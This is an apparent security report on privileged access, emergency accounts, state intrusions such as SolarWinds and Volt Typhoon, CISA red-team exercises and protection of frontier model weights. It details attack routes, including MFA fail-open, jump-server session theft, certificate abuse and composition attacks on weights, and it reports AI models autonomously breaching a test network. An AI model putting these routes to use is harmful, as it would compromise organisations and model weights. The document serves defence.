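Unused rights return because people notice a missing permission immediately but rarely notice an extra one. An engineer who cannot open a file complains within minutes, and an administrator under pressure adds the engineer to a group with access to that file and much else. Oso describes access that is granted to unblock a project or run a single report and then never revoked.

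Dunagan and colleagues found the same habits in 2007. People who moved from one set of servers to another kept their rights on the first. Someone preparing a demonstration would give a large group access to a machine because the presenter had not yet been chosen, then forget about it. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but nobody could see their combined effect.

Ready-made bundles of permissions make this worse. In the Salesforce customer databases that Oso examined, companies managed over 80% of access through fixed profiles, which gain new permissions as the business adds features. Administrators made up about 5% of users at many companies but nearly 30% at some.

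Control paths come back even if nobody grants new privileges, because a single login by a highly privileged account on the wrong machine can create one. Ngo attributes their return mainly to administrators' configuration mistakes and logins that break the rules.

A clean-up can wear off quickly. Suppose a company cuts its access grants from 10,000 to 4,000, then adds 300 a month and removes 50. It will be back at 10,000 in two years. If every new grant instead expires after six months, at most 300 × 6 = 1,800 of them are active at once, and the total levels off at 5,800. This works only if people let grants expire, and an employee who gets a renewal reminder for access they might need one day will probably click "renew".

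## When are emergency accounts needed, and how do they become a way in?

Organisations need emergency accounts, also called break-glass accounts, when the login service, the second factor or the approval system fails and the people who could repair it can only get in through that same system. These accounts work without the parts most likely to fail. Those parts also keep intruders out, so an intruder who steals an emergency account bypasses them too.

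### How administrators lock themselves out

Suppose everyone at Dana's company has to activate the Global Administrator role before using it. A colleague's mistake in an access policy then blocks every sign-in. Dana could correct the policy in a minute but can't sign in to activate the role.

Microsoft lists other ways for this to happen. A company's outside identity provider may go down. A mobile network failure may block the calls and text messages that are the administrators' only second factor. The last Global Administrator may leave, and someone may then delete their account on the company's own servers. Nobody may be left to approve a role, as in the lockout described earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds security incidents, since defenders may need a way back into systems that an intruder has disrupted.

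### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook disconnected its own data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that a command run during routine maintenance, meant to check the capacity of the network linking the data centres, had instead taken down every connection. Software that should have blocked the command had a bug.

The failure then spread to Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its sites. These servers were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, and all of them did.

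Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through either the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many of their repair tools also depended on the name servers. The company had to send people to the buildings, which are hard to enter and contain equipment that is hard to modify even with physical access. According to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, the outage lasted more than seven hours.

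A password in a safe would not have solved this problem, because the engineers had no working network to use it on. Emergency access needs a connection, a trustworthy computer and working tools as well as an account.

The engineers also had to restart services gradually. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook had never rehearsed losing the entire network between its data centres, but it credits the smooth restart to regular drills in which it deliberately takes a data centre or a whole region offline.

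### The standard design

Microsoft's rules for emergency accounts in Entra ID mostly remove things that could fail.

| Rule | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| At least two accounts | One account or its key stops working |
| No link to one person or to anyone's own phone | That person leaves or is out of reach |
| Accounts exist only in the cloud | The company's own servers or an outside login provider go down |
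| A different login method from the one administrators normally use | One fault disables every administrator |
| Permanently active Global Administrator role | Nobody can activate or approve a role |
| Exemption from access policies that block or restrict sign-in | A mistaken policy blocks everyone |
| No expiry and no automatic clean-up | The account disappears because nobody uses it |

The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to disable privileged access after 45 days without use. A company that automates this has to exclude its emergency accounts, or it could easily disable them by accident.

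Microsoft recommends keeping the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations. *Break Glass Done Properly*, a guide for administrators, suggests splitting a long random password between two places so that nobody can get all of it from one. This makes theft harder but a lockout more likely. If staff have an independent 5% chance of being unable to reach each safe in an emergency, they will be unable to retrieve the full password about 9.8% of the time (1 − 0.95²).

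Secret sharing reduces this risk by turning the password into three parts. Any two can rebuild it, while one alone reveals nothing. Staff then fail to recover the password only if at least two of the three safes are out of reach, a chance of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. A thief still has to open two safes. The calculation assumes that the safes fail independently, so they should not all be in the same city. This doesn't work for a physical security key, but a company can keep the key in one safe and its PIN in another.

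The Australian Signals Directorate warns that nobody can trace the use of a shared emergency account directly to an individual and that the system may not record it, so staff should write down who used the account, why, and what they changed. Microsoft also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes people more accountable and lets them work remotely but increases the number of powerful accounts to protect.

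Every sign-in to an emergency account should trigger an alert. Microsoft's sample alert goes off when the sign-in count exceeds zero and has the highest severity. The alert should reach someone outside the affected systems, because an intruder with a Global Administrator's powers may be able to switch off later alerts.

Microsoft calls for a drill of emergency accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Someone signs in and performs an administrative task, and the team checks that the alert arrives, the list of authorised people is current and nobody has registered a personal phone on the account. The drill also includes changing the safe combinations. Any device the login depends on should have two routes to the internet that cannot fail for the same reason, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile network.

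After each use of an emergency account, a review team determines whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks the logs to see what the person did. Under the Australian rules, each account has a custodian, who is normally the only person who knows its credentials. If anyone else uses them, the custodian replaces them and tests the new ones.

### Microsoft's second-factor rule

Microsoft now requires a second factor for emergency accounts too. Truesec's *How to Securely Manage Your Emergency Accounts in Microsoft Azure* reports that companies often exempted these accounts from multi-factor login and relied on a long password alone, so that the accounts would still work if the second factor failed.

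Microsoft began enforcing the requirement in October 2024 for its main administrative websites and in October 2025 for command-line tools and other programs that change cloud resources. Customers could postpone the later phase until 1 July 2026. Microsoft (2026) also announced that from 9 February 2026 it would enforce the requirement for everyone who signs in to the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Customers cannot opt out, and exemptions in their own access policies have no effect. The requirement applies only to Microsoft's public cloud, not to the separate clouds Microsoft runs for governments.

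A company should still exempt emergency accounts from its own policies, which might require an approved device or a service that is down. To meet Microsoft's requirement, it can register a passkey on a physical security key or use a certificate. A security key in a safe doesn't depend on a phone network, so it is available in most of the emergencies on Microsoft's list.

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a workshop guide, still gives the older advice to exclude at least one account from all multi-factor requirements. A company that follows it could find in an emergency that someone who signs in to the command-line tools with only a password can view cloud resources but gets an error when trying to change them. Microsoft's support staff can temporarily lift the multi-factor requirement, but only a Global Administrator can ask them to, which may be little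 help if all the Global Administrators are locked out.

No account in Entra ID will work if Entra ID is down. Microsoft advises companies to keep separate emergency access for on-premises systems and cloud services, with neither depending on the other.

### Why a state intruder would want one

Unlike Dana's account, an emergency account always has high privilege, so an intruder who steals one doesn't have to wait for elevation or get past an approver. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* points out that the intruder also needs no software exploit and little movement between machines. The industry group also warns that organisations often neglect to change or test the credentials.

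Security software often looks for departures from a person's usual behaviour, but an emergency account that someone uses four times a year has little usual behaviour to compare against. Because sign-ins are so rare, a company can instead treat any unplanned one as an attack until someone explains it, which is a simpler and probably better test. This test works badly during a drill, when the monitoring staff expect a sign-in, and during a real emergency, when almost everything looks unusual. An intruder who has read the drill schedule could sign in during a drill, so the team should match every recorded sign-in to a person afterwards.

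Microsoft suggests putting emergency accounts in a group that the access policies exempt. An intruder who can add members to that group may not need an emergency account, because they can exempt an account of their own. The company therefore also needs an alert for changes to the group.

A security key in a safe is hard to steal over a network, but an intruder could cause an outage to make someone take it out. If Dana then plugs the key into the nearest laptop and that laptop is compromised, the intruder can use the session. Microsoft therefore requires a designated secure workstation for these accounts. The workstation has to start and connect even when the company's usual services are down, or Dana will be tempted to use another computer.

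Russian state operators have used a forced failure in a similar way. *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* (2022), a joint advisory from the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an intrusion at a non-governmental organisation that began as early as May 2021.

The operators guessed the simple password of a dormant account. The organisation's multi-factor service, Duo, had dropped the account for inactivity, but the account still worked in Active Directory, and Duo's default settings let the operators register their own device. They exploited a Windows flaw to become administrators and edited a file on a domain controller so that it could no longer contact Duo. By default, Duo's Windows software let people in without a second factor if it could not reach the service, so the operators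 now needed only passwords. They then took over more accounts and reached the organisation's email and cloud storage.

In this case, state operators cut off Duo, a security service, because they knew the system would fall back to something weaker. They already had administrator rights by then, and the account was not a break-glass account. The FBI and CISA note that any multi-factor product can fail open in this way, and they advise organisations to check their settings for it.

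There appears to be no confirmed public case of a state intruder using a break-glass account. NHI Mgmt Group's *Break glass accounts expose the real problem in emergency access* cites an intrusion at Uber, but that involved administrator credentials written into software, which is a different mistake. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because victims seldom disclose which accounts an intruder used.

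### Emergency access to model weights

An AI developer can recover from losing access to a model for a day, despite the lost time and money, but it cannot take back a model that someone has copied. Emergency access should therefore let staff restore service without letting anyone read the weights.

Suppose a day's outage costs $3 million and the theft of a model costs $1 billion. An emergency route that includes read access to the weights and saves two days of outage a year is worth $6 million, so it is worth having only if it adds less than 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. Now suppose a route without read access would save all but three hours of that time. Read access is then worth only $375,000 a year, and the limit falls to about 0.04 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk of theft that precisely, so it seems better to leave read access out.

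Facebook's account takes a similar view, though less was at stake. The company's security measures slowed the repair, but the account argues that much better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

Commvault's *Break-glass account* describes an emergency account in the company's data-protection software that can do little besides repair login settings and manage users. Even these powers could be too much when protecting model weights, because someone who can reset a researcher's login can sign in as the researcher. Permission to read the weights therefore has to depend on something the emergency account cannot change.

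Two-party authorization for operations on the most sensitive models' weights would help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, calls for this and requires at least one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian. A company could enforce two-party authorization by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

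The draft also puts the weights in weight enclaves, isolated parts of a data centre where only approved, signed code can run with direct access to the weights. An emergency account could restart a signed program there, but it could not run a new one that copies files, as long as the account cannot approve code.

Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave an enclave. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy, so a day of emergency access would expose roughly 1% of it. The limit is useful only if nobody can raise it remotely during a crisis.

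Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a rule for emergency accounts. Availability is one of their aims, but some of their measures reduce it. For example, they require two encryption devices in a row on each link between facilities. If each device were out of service for 0.1% of the year, at different times, the link would be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours with one device. They list as an open question how to arrange backups for devices that cut the connection when they fail.

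The main commercial objection to strict emergency access is the losses from interrupted training runs. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a stopped run wastes $4.8 million a day. Most stoppages should not require anyone to read the weights, though, because training software saves the model at intervals, and a signed program can load the last saved copy and resume the run.

A fault in the saved copy or in the model's weights is harder to handle, because an engineer may have to examine it directly. The company then has to wait for two authorised people. Keeping two on call at all hours would cost far less than a day of idle chips, and it seems safer than giving one engineer an emergency key.

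Urgent shutdowns are a better argument against requiring two people, because a few minutes may matter if a model is causing harm or an intruder is copying it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose catalogue of controls the draft builds on, tells organisations to consider the risk of a two-person rule when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

Stopping a run does not require reading the model's weights, so a company could let any one person on duty stop a run but require two people to restart it or open the weight files. A dishonest employee could then stop a run out of spite, and an intruder could stop one to make staff take the emergency keys out of their safes. Either would be expensive, but neither would expose the weights if the emergency keys do not give access to them.

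Staff should also be able to stop a run without relying on the company's login service. Facebook's engineers had to travel to their data centres to regain control. An AI developer may not have time for that, so staff already on site need the authority and a physical means to cut the power or the network.

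## Do tiering, dedicated workstations and temporary access stop state operators?

These controls probably stop some state operations and slow others, but no public evidence shows that they reliably keep out a state that has chosen a specific target. In several of the best-documented intrusions, the spies used a supplier's software update, a program's permissions or a stolen signing key, and restricting human administrators would have done little to stop them. Where the intruders needed an administrator's account, stricter tiers or separate workstations would often have blocked that route, though the intruders might have found another.

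### How good is the evidence?

Nobody has run a controlled trial comparing how well organisations with and without tiers withstand attacks by intelligence services. Victims choose what to disclose and rarely publish how they had arranged their administrators' accounts. Successful defences are even harder to find, because a company may never learn that its tiers worked if an intruder steals a technician's password hash, finds that it opens nothing important and gives up.

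Only intrusions that someone detected become public. An account of one shows which route the spies took, so readers can work out which controls would have obstructed them. It doesn't show how often those controls would have kept the spies out, because an intruder who finds one route closed will look for another.

The most useful evidence probably comes from exercises by CISA, the US cyber security agency, whose red team attacks organisations to test them and records every step. Government investigations of real intrusions describe actual spies, but investigators have to reconstruct events from whatever logs survive. A victim's own account is weaker because the victim has a reputation to protect. Insurers have many more cases than anyone else, but nearly all involve criminals. Vendors' claims that their product would have stopped a famous breach deserve the least weight, since nobody can check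 them.

### SolarWinds

In the spring of 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network monitoring product from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The US government later said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Orion was a good starting point because monitoring software has to reach many servers, and customers often gave it powerful accounts. The intruders collected administrators' credentials from there. At some victims they also stole the signing key of the server that authenticates the organisation's users to Microsoft's cloud. With that key they could forge login tokens for almost any user and falsely mark the second-factor check as passed.

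Under a strict tier model, the signing server belongs in Tier 0, and so does Orion if it can control anything in Tier 0. An organisation that kept Orion in Tier 1 and never let a Tier 0 account log on to it would have forced the intruders to find another way to the signing server. That would have delayed them and might have stopped them at some victims.

Dedicated workstations would not have stopped the backdoor, because it arrived in a signed update from a trusted supplier and ran on a server. Temporary access would have made stolen administrator passwords less useful, but the attackers needed only a forged token for an ordinary employee to read that employee's email. Following TrustedSec's advice to keep the top cloud roles in cloud-only accounts would probably have protected those roles, because the stolen key was used to forge tokens for users of the on-premises system.

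A simple firewall rule might have done more against the SolarWinds campaign than tiering, dedicated workstations or temporary access. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that blocking the Orion server's outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the malware, and that some organisations with such a firewall had avoided further intrusion. The security company FireEye uncovered the campaign in December 2020 after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

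### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that has broken into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. In February 2024, US and allied agencies reported that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. It had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

The group usually enters through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall. It then obtains an administrator's credentials, which in some cases were stored insecurely on the device itself. It uses them to open a remote desktop session on a domain controller, then copies the database of password hashes and cracks the hashes elsewhere. At one victim it appears to have taken the database from three domain controllers over four years, presumably to keep up with password changes.

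Tiers and dedicated workstations would probably have blocked this route. Under the logon rule, a domain administrator's credential should not be on a firewall. If the domain controllers had also accepted remote administration only from privileged access workstations, a valid password would not have been enough.

Temporary access looks much weaker here. An intruder with five years can easily wait two or three days for the next elevation. The group sometimes avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours to avoid standing out, and it could just as easily act only while an administrator's access was elevated. Once it has the whole password database, it can also forge login tickets that list it as a member of any security group, bypassing the request system.

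### Two breaches of Microsoft

In late November 2023 the SVR guessed the password of an account in an old Microsoft test environment. The account had no second factor. According to Microsoft, which calls this group Midnight Blizzard, the account gave the intruders control of an old test application with high privileges in the company's corporate systems. They used it to create further applications, gave these access to mailboxes, and read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024.

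Microsoft already had secure administrator workstations and temporary roles. Neither helped much, because the intruders took over a program's standing permissions and did not need an administrator's laptop. The control rule forbids letting a test environment control a production one, which is what happened here. Microsoft wrote that rule and still missed a control path in its own network, which suggests how hard it is to find them all.

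The other breach began in May 2023, when a Chinese group known as Storm-0558 started reading email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. It forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, business email accepted those tokens too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement contributed to an outage.

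None of the four controls would have helped a customer, because the forged tokens were signed with Microsoft's own key. The State Department caught the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mail. Under the clean source principle, the provider's signing key is a dependency of every customer that relies on its login system. An AI developer that rents its identity system has the same dependency. It can do little about it beyond requiring another check, under its own control, before anyone reads the weights.

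### Network devices and industrial controllers

Routers, firewalls and remote-access servers sit at the edge of a network and often run no security software to detect intruders. In August 2025, US and allied agencies described a Chinese campaign that relied on publicly known flaws in such devices to target telecoms companies. One of these flaws, in Cisco's router software, lets an outsider create a fully privileged account on the router.

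That intruder never has to steal an administrator's password. Tiers still affect how far the intruder can get, because a router that carries only encrypted traffic and stores no powerful credentials is a poor starting point for reaching a domain controller. But if administrators log in to the routers with the same passwords they use elsewhere, an intruder who controls a router can capture those passwords.

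Attackers can reach some targets in even fewer steps. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued jointly with several other agencies, warns of attacks on internet-connected industrial controllers. An intruder who can reach such a controller directly has no reason to go through the company's administrators.

### CISA's red-team exercises

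CISA has published accounts of exercises in which its red team took over the whole Windows domain at a federal agency and at three critical infrastructure organisations. None of the routes to the domain needed a previously unknown software flaw. The organisations had many of the right controls, but the testers got through gaps in them.

In 2023, CISA imitated a state intruder at a federal agency for about five months, without warning the agency's defenders and without being detected. It then worked with the defenders for three months. The testers first took over a group of Unix servers through an unpatched web server, but lacked the credentials to move from there into the Windows network. They got into the Windows network separately by phishing one employee.

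The testers found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. It included the passwords of two powerful service accounts, which had not been changed in more than eight years. The agency's identity management product blocked pass-the-hash, but these accounts were not enrolled in it. The testers could also take over the sessions of users who were already logged in.

The testers then gained control of the domain through a lapse in tiering. The agency had separate jump servers for workstation administrators and server administrators, but server administrators and domain administrators occasionally shared one. The testers used a server administrator's credentials to take over a shared jump server and waited for a domain administrator to log in. They then stole that administrator's session and used it to copy every credential in the domain.

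Strict tiers would have blocked that last step. Temporary access would not have helped much, because the testers stole a live session and were prepared to wait for it. CISA found no noticeable extra protection on the agency's most sensitive servers, and advised it to let only designated accounts administer them, and only from particular workstations or network enclaves.

Defenders may not notice a large theft. A bug in one of the red team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 125 afternoons, less time than the red team spent in the network.

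CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise of about three months against a critical infrastructure organisation. Phishing failed, so the testers got in through a backdoor that an earlier security test had left on a web server. A badly configured file share gave them 61 private login keys, two of which belonged to accounts with full control of hundreds of Linux servers. They compromised a domain controller after about two weeks.

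The organisation's administrators also had dedicated workstations that they used on several sensitive networks. The testers could not reach those networks, so they infected the workstations, hoping that someone would later connect one to a sensitive network. They did this through the server that managed most of the organisation's Windows machines, including these workstations. The workstations' dependency on device management, a risk covered by the clean source principle, made them no safer than the management server.

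The testers controlled the workstations for several weeks but never received a signal from a sensitive network. Either nobody moved the machines to one, or the sensitive networks blocked the signal. The workstations failed to keep the testers out, but the separation between networks seems to have worked.

This organisation's defenders did better than the agency's. They noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusual lengths of time, and over several weeks they reduced the testers' access to four machines. A CISA warning about the flaw the testers had used to get in helped them.

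In August 2026 CISA published "A Tale of Two SOCs", which compares simulated attacks on a government services body and a water utility. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for intrusions.) According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the testers used nearly identical methods against both organisations and took full control of both.

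At the government body, the testers found a web application with default passwords, used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, and reached four workstations. A faulty template in the service that issues login certificates then allowed an ordinary user to request a certificate in an administrator's name (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). Tiering does not address this flaw unless somebody examines the certificate service as part of Tier 0. A dedicated workstation does not help either, because the attack does not involve the administrator's computer.

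The utility's staff spotted the testers' code on three workstations and disconnected them after 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The exercise then had to continue on the assumption that an intruder was already inside. The testers took control of the domain using a service account's password, which they found in plain text in a file on a device management server. Starks (2026) counts this as a pass for the utility in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. That is a fair judgment of the utility's detection, but an AI developer that lost control of its domain this way could also have lost its weights.

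The testers read email in both organisations by taking over cloud applications. Applications can hold their own permissions, which the login rules for people do not cover. Microsoft sells a control that would apply such rules to applications, but IntelFusions reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use it. CISA's advice after the two exercises includes treating device management servers as Tier 0.

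An older exercise ended better for the defenders. CISA (2023) tested a large organisation whose approach to security CISA considered mature. The testers started from two workstations at separate sites, moved between sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. Second-factor prompts kept them out of one of the most sensitive systems, and they ran out of time to reach another, though a state intruder would have had more time.

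These exercises show that partial versions of tiering and dedicated workstations fail against a competent team within weeks or months. No organisation had applied them fully, so the exercises do not show that full versions fail. Most organisations have only partial versions, and even the National Security Agency struggled to do better after the Snowden leaks.

### What insurers' data can tell

Insurers see enough incidents to compare companies that have a security control with companies that do not. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to security questionnaires against their claims. Companies with privileged access management had nearly three times lower odds of an incident, one of the strongest associations found. The odds were more than five times lower at companies that used hardening, which means removing unneeded features and tightening default settings,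 but only about 1.4 times lower at those with broad use of multi-factor login.

The control may explain little of the association, because careful companies may be more likely to buy it. For example, a market might have equal numbers of careful companies, with a 1% yearly chance of an incident, and careless ones, with a 9% chance. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones buy a privileged access product that has no effect, 2.6% of the buyers will have an incident each year, compared with 7.4% of the others. The product would appear to cut the odds of an incident by about two-thirds, which is close to what Marsh McLennan found.

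A ransomware gang wants money from anyone who will pay, so a company can often protect itself by being harder to break into than its neighbours. A state that wants a particular developer's model cannot get it from a softer target, so it will keep trying. Insurers also learn mainly about losses that victims notice and claim for, so they may never hear about a quiet theft of files. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, which makes such attacks even scarcer in insurers' data.

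The figures are still decent evidence that privileged access controls are worth having against criminals. This has some value for an AI developer because criminals may also steal weights or sell their access to a state.

### AI models as intruders

All the evidence so far concerns human attackers, whose skill is expensive. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results suggesting that attackers may no longer need that human skill. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

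*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes a test of whether a model could find its own way through an office network whose design had passed a security review. AISI had built a weak path into its earlier networks for the models to find, but not into this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI spent five months on the network, worked with SpecterOps, and had the NCSC review the design.

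GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower 95% confidence bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is 78% (0.05^(1/12)), which is still very high.

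AI cyber capability has advanced quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months.

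No defenders were watching the network during the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI tested one network as a whole, so the result does not show the separate effects of tiers, workstations or temporary access. A network that holds office files is also a different target from a weight enclave.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. This limit matters less for states, which can use models that anyone may download. In AISI's 2025 tests, such models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months, and the gap was smaller in later tests.

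Other tests support the same conclusion, with some qualifications. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a separate evaluator, found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category. AISI also tested models on its own cloud systems. It reports that one of them, for less than £150, found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. This was a real environment run by people who work on these risks professionally, though experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the rest.

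RAND's attacker classes assume that capability rises with budget. A $168 run is well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur, and the $10 million it allows a standard state operation would pay for almost 60,000 such runs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied real attackers who used AI and found patterns that cast doubt on judging an attacker's danger by technical sophistication. RAND's classes may therefore understate what a small group can do, although people, patience and access to insiders still cost money.

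When attacks take little effort, some defences weaken more than others. An unnoticed control path is less likely to stay that way when an AI model can search for one overnight. A faster intruder still has to wait until an administrator next gets elevated access, but software can wait on many machines with almost no effort.

Detection becomes more valuable. If an attack takes 30 steps and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one, only about 4% of attempts go unnoticed (0.9³⁰). But if defenders only remove the intruder each time, twenty attempts have about a 58% chance of at least one success and cost roughly $3,400 in total, so defenders have to find and close the route after the first attempt. The water utility's staff reacted within 20 minutes, while the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a good team could plausibly interrupt such an attack.

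The NCSC responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). An AI developer's revised assessment should assume that an intruder will find any control path left open.

### Controls against routes

The table rates each control against the routes in this section. "Delays" means the intruder has to wait or find a further step. "Exposes" means the intruder has to do something defenders can notice, such as asking an approver for access. The ratings are judgements based on the cases, assuming the organisation has set up each control correctly and applies it without exceptions.

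| Route to high privilege | Tiers | Dedicated workstations | Just-in-time access | Two-party authorization of named actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a domain administrator's session from a shared server | Blocks | Blocks, if domain controllers refuse all other machines | Delays | Exposes |
| Waiting on an administrator's everyday laptop | No effect | Blocks | Delays | Exposes |
| Taking over the device management server | Blocks, if the server is in Tier 0 | No effect, if the server also manages the workstations | Delays | Exposes |
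| Finding a service account's password in a file | Delays | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Requesting a certificate in an administrator's name | Blocks, if someone checks the certificate service as Tier 0 | No effect | No effect | Exposes |
| Hiding a backdoor in a supplier's update | Delays | No effect | Delays | Exposes |
| Taking over an application with standing permissions | Blocks, if the control rule covers applications | No effect | No effect | Exposes, if new permissions need approval |
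| Exploiting a flaw in a firewall or router | Delays | Delays | Delays | Exposes |
| Forging logins with a cloud provider's stolen key | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless approval uses a separate login system |

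## Who can read a frontier model's weights, and which tier does each role belong in?

Three groups can read a frontier model's weights: people who can open the files, people who can run code on a server that has loaded them, and people who can change the rules about who may do either. An access list usually names only the first group. People who can change the rules belong in Tier 0, along with the systems they use to do it. People in the first two groups who cannot change the rules belong in a closed-off part of Tier 1. Staff who only send text to the model can stay in Tier 2.

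### The roles

RAND considers five settings in which a developer may use a model's weights: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the service for outside customers, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting has its own engineers, and other people run the underlying machines.

Those machines form a cluster, a large group of linked servers. A job is a program that someone submits to the cluster, and the scheduler is the software that controls where and when it runs. The build system turns engineers' source code into the programs the servers run. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, fine-tuning means training it a little further, and interpretability research studies what happens inside it.

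The tiers in the table are proposals. They apply the control rule to the weights instead of to Active Directory.

| Role | How it can reach the weights | Proposed tier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity administrators | Add anyone to the access list, or reset a researcher's login and use it | Tier 0 |
| Key administrators | Let an account decrypt the stored weights | Tier 0 |
| Storage administrators | Copy the files, and sometimes change their permissions | Tier 0 if they set permissions, otherwise closed part of Tier 1 |
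| Cluster administrators | Read the memory of servers that have loaded the model | Tier 0 |
| Owners of the job scheduler | Run a job under any identity the scheduler can assign | Tier 0 |
| Owners of the build system | Add code to a program that reads the weights | Tier 0 |
| Training engineers | Run their own code on servers that hold the weights | Closed part of Tier 1 |
| Inference engineers | Change the program that loads the weights to answer requests | Closed part of Tier 1 |
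| Interpretability and fine-tuning researchers | Run new code that reads or changes the weights | Closed part of Tier 1 |
| Cloud provider's staff | Control the buildings, the servers and often the key service | Outside the company's tiers, but as powerful as Tier 0 |
| AI agents with an employee's credentials | Do whatever the employee's account can do | The employee's tier |
| AI agents with a service credential | Do whatever the service account can do | The tier of the most powerful thing the account can control |
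| Staff who only send the model text | Receive the model's answers | Tier 2 |

Encryption limits which of these roles can read the weights. A storage administrator who copies an encrypted file can't read it without the key. But chips have to compute on unencrypted weights, so a cluster administrator may be able to read them from a server's memory unless the hardware prevents it.

Putting the scheduler and the build system in Tier 0 will probably meet the most resistance, because engineers tend to think of both as ordinary tools. The SolarWinds intruders added code to a program that other people trusted. An intruder in a developer's build system could do the same to the program that loads the weights, and the storage logs would show only that program opening its usual files.

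Cloud staff are hard to assign to a tier because the developer neither employs them nor sees everything they do. RAND's SL3 measures bar every third-party service from the weights and call for machines not shared with the cloud provider's other customers. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet the SL4 storage requirements, though a more specialised one might. Customers who run the model on their own premises pose the same problem, because their administrators have the powers of cluster administrators over that copy.

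### Why the enterprise access model fits poorly

Microsoft's enterprise access model, which replaced the three tiers with planes, would treat most researchers as users of the data and workload plane. That suits an employee who looks up customer records through an application that limits what they can see and that they cannot rewrite. But an AI researcher writes the application, which runs on a server with the weights in memory and can do anything its account permits.

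Restricting what the code may do is harder than it sounds. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. One call reveals almost nothing, but a researcher who calls it for every position gets the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each permitted. RAND also notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives full access to the weights, so many researchers would not need such an attack.

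Researchers do not belong in the administrators' tier either. Administrators' workstations and servers are secure largely because they run only programs on an approved list, but research requires running new programs.

Putting the weight servers in a closed part of Tier 1 is a compromise. Under the original control rule, an account may control other systems in its own tier, so an administrator of the payroll server could also administer a server that holds weights. If the weight servers are closed off, only Tier 0 can control them from outside. People inside can run research code but cannot change who else has access.

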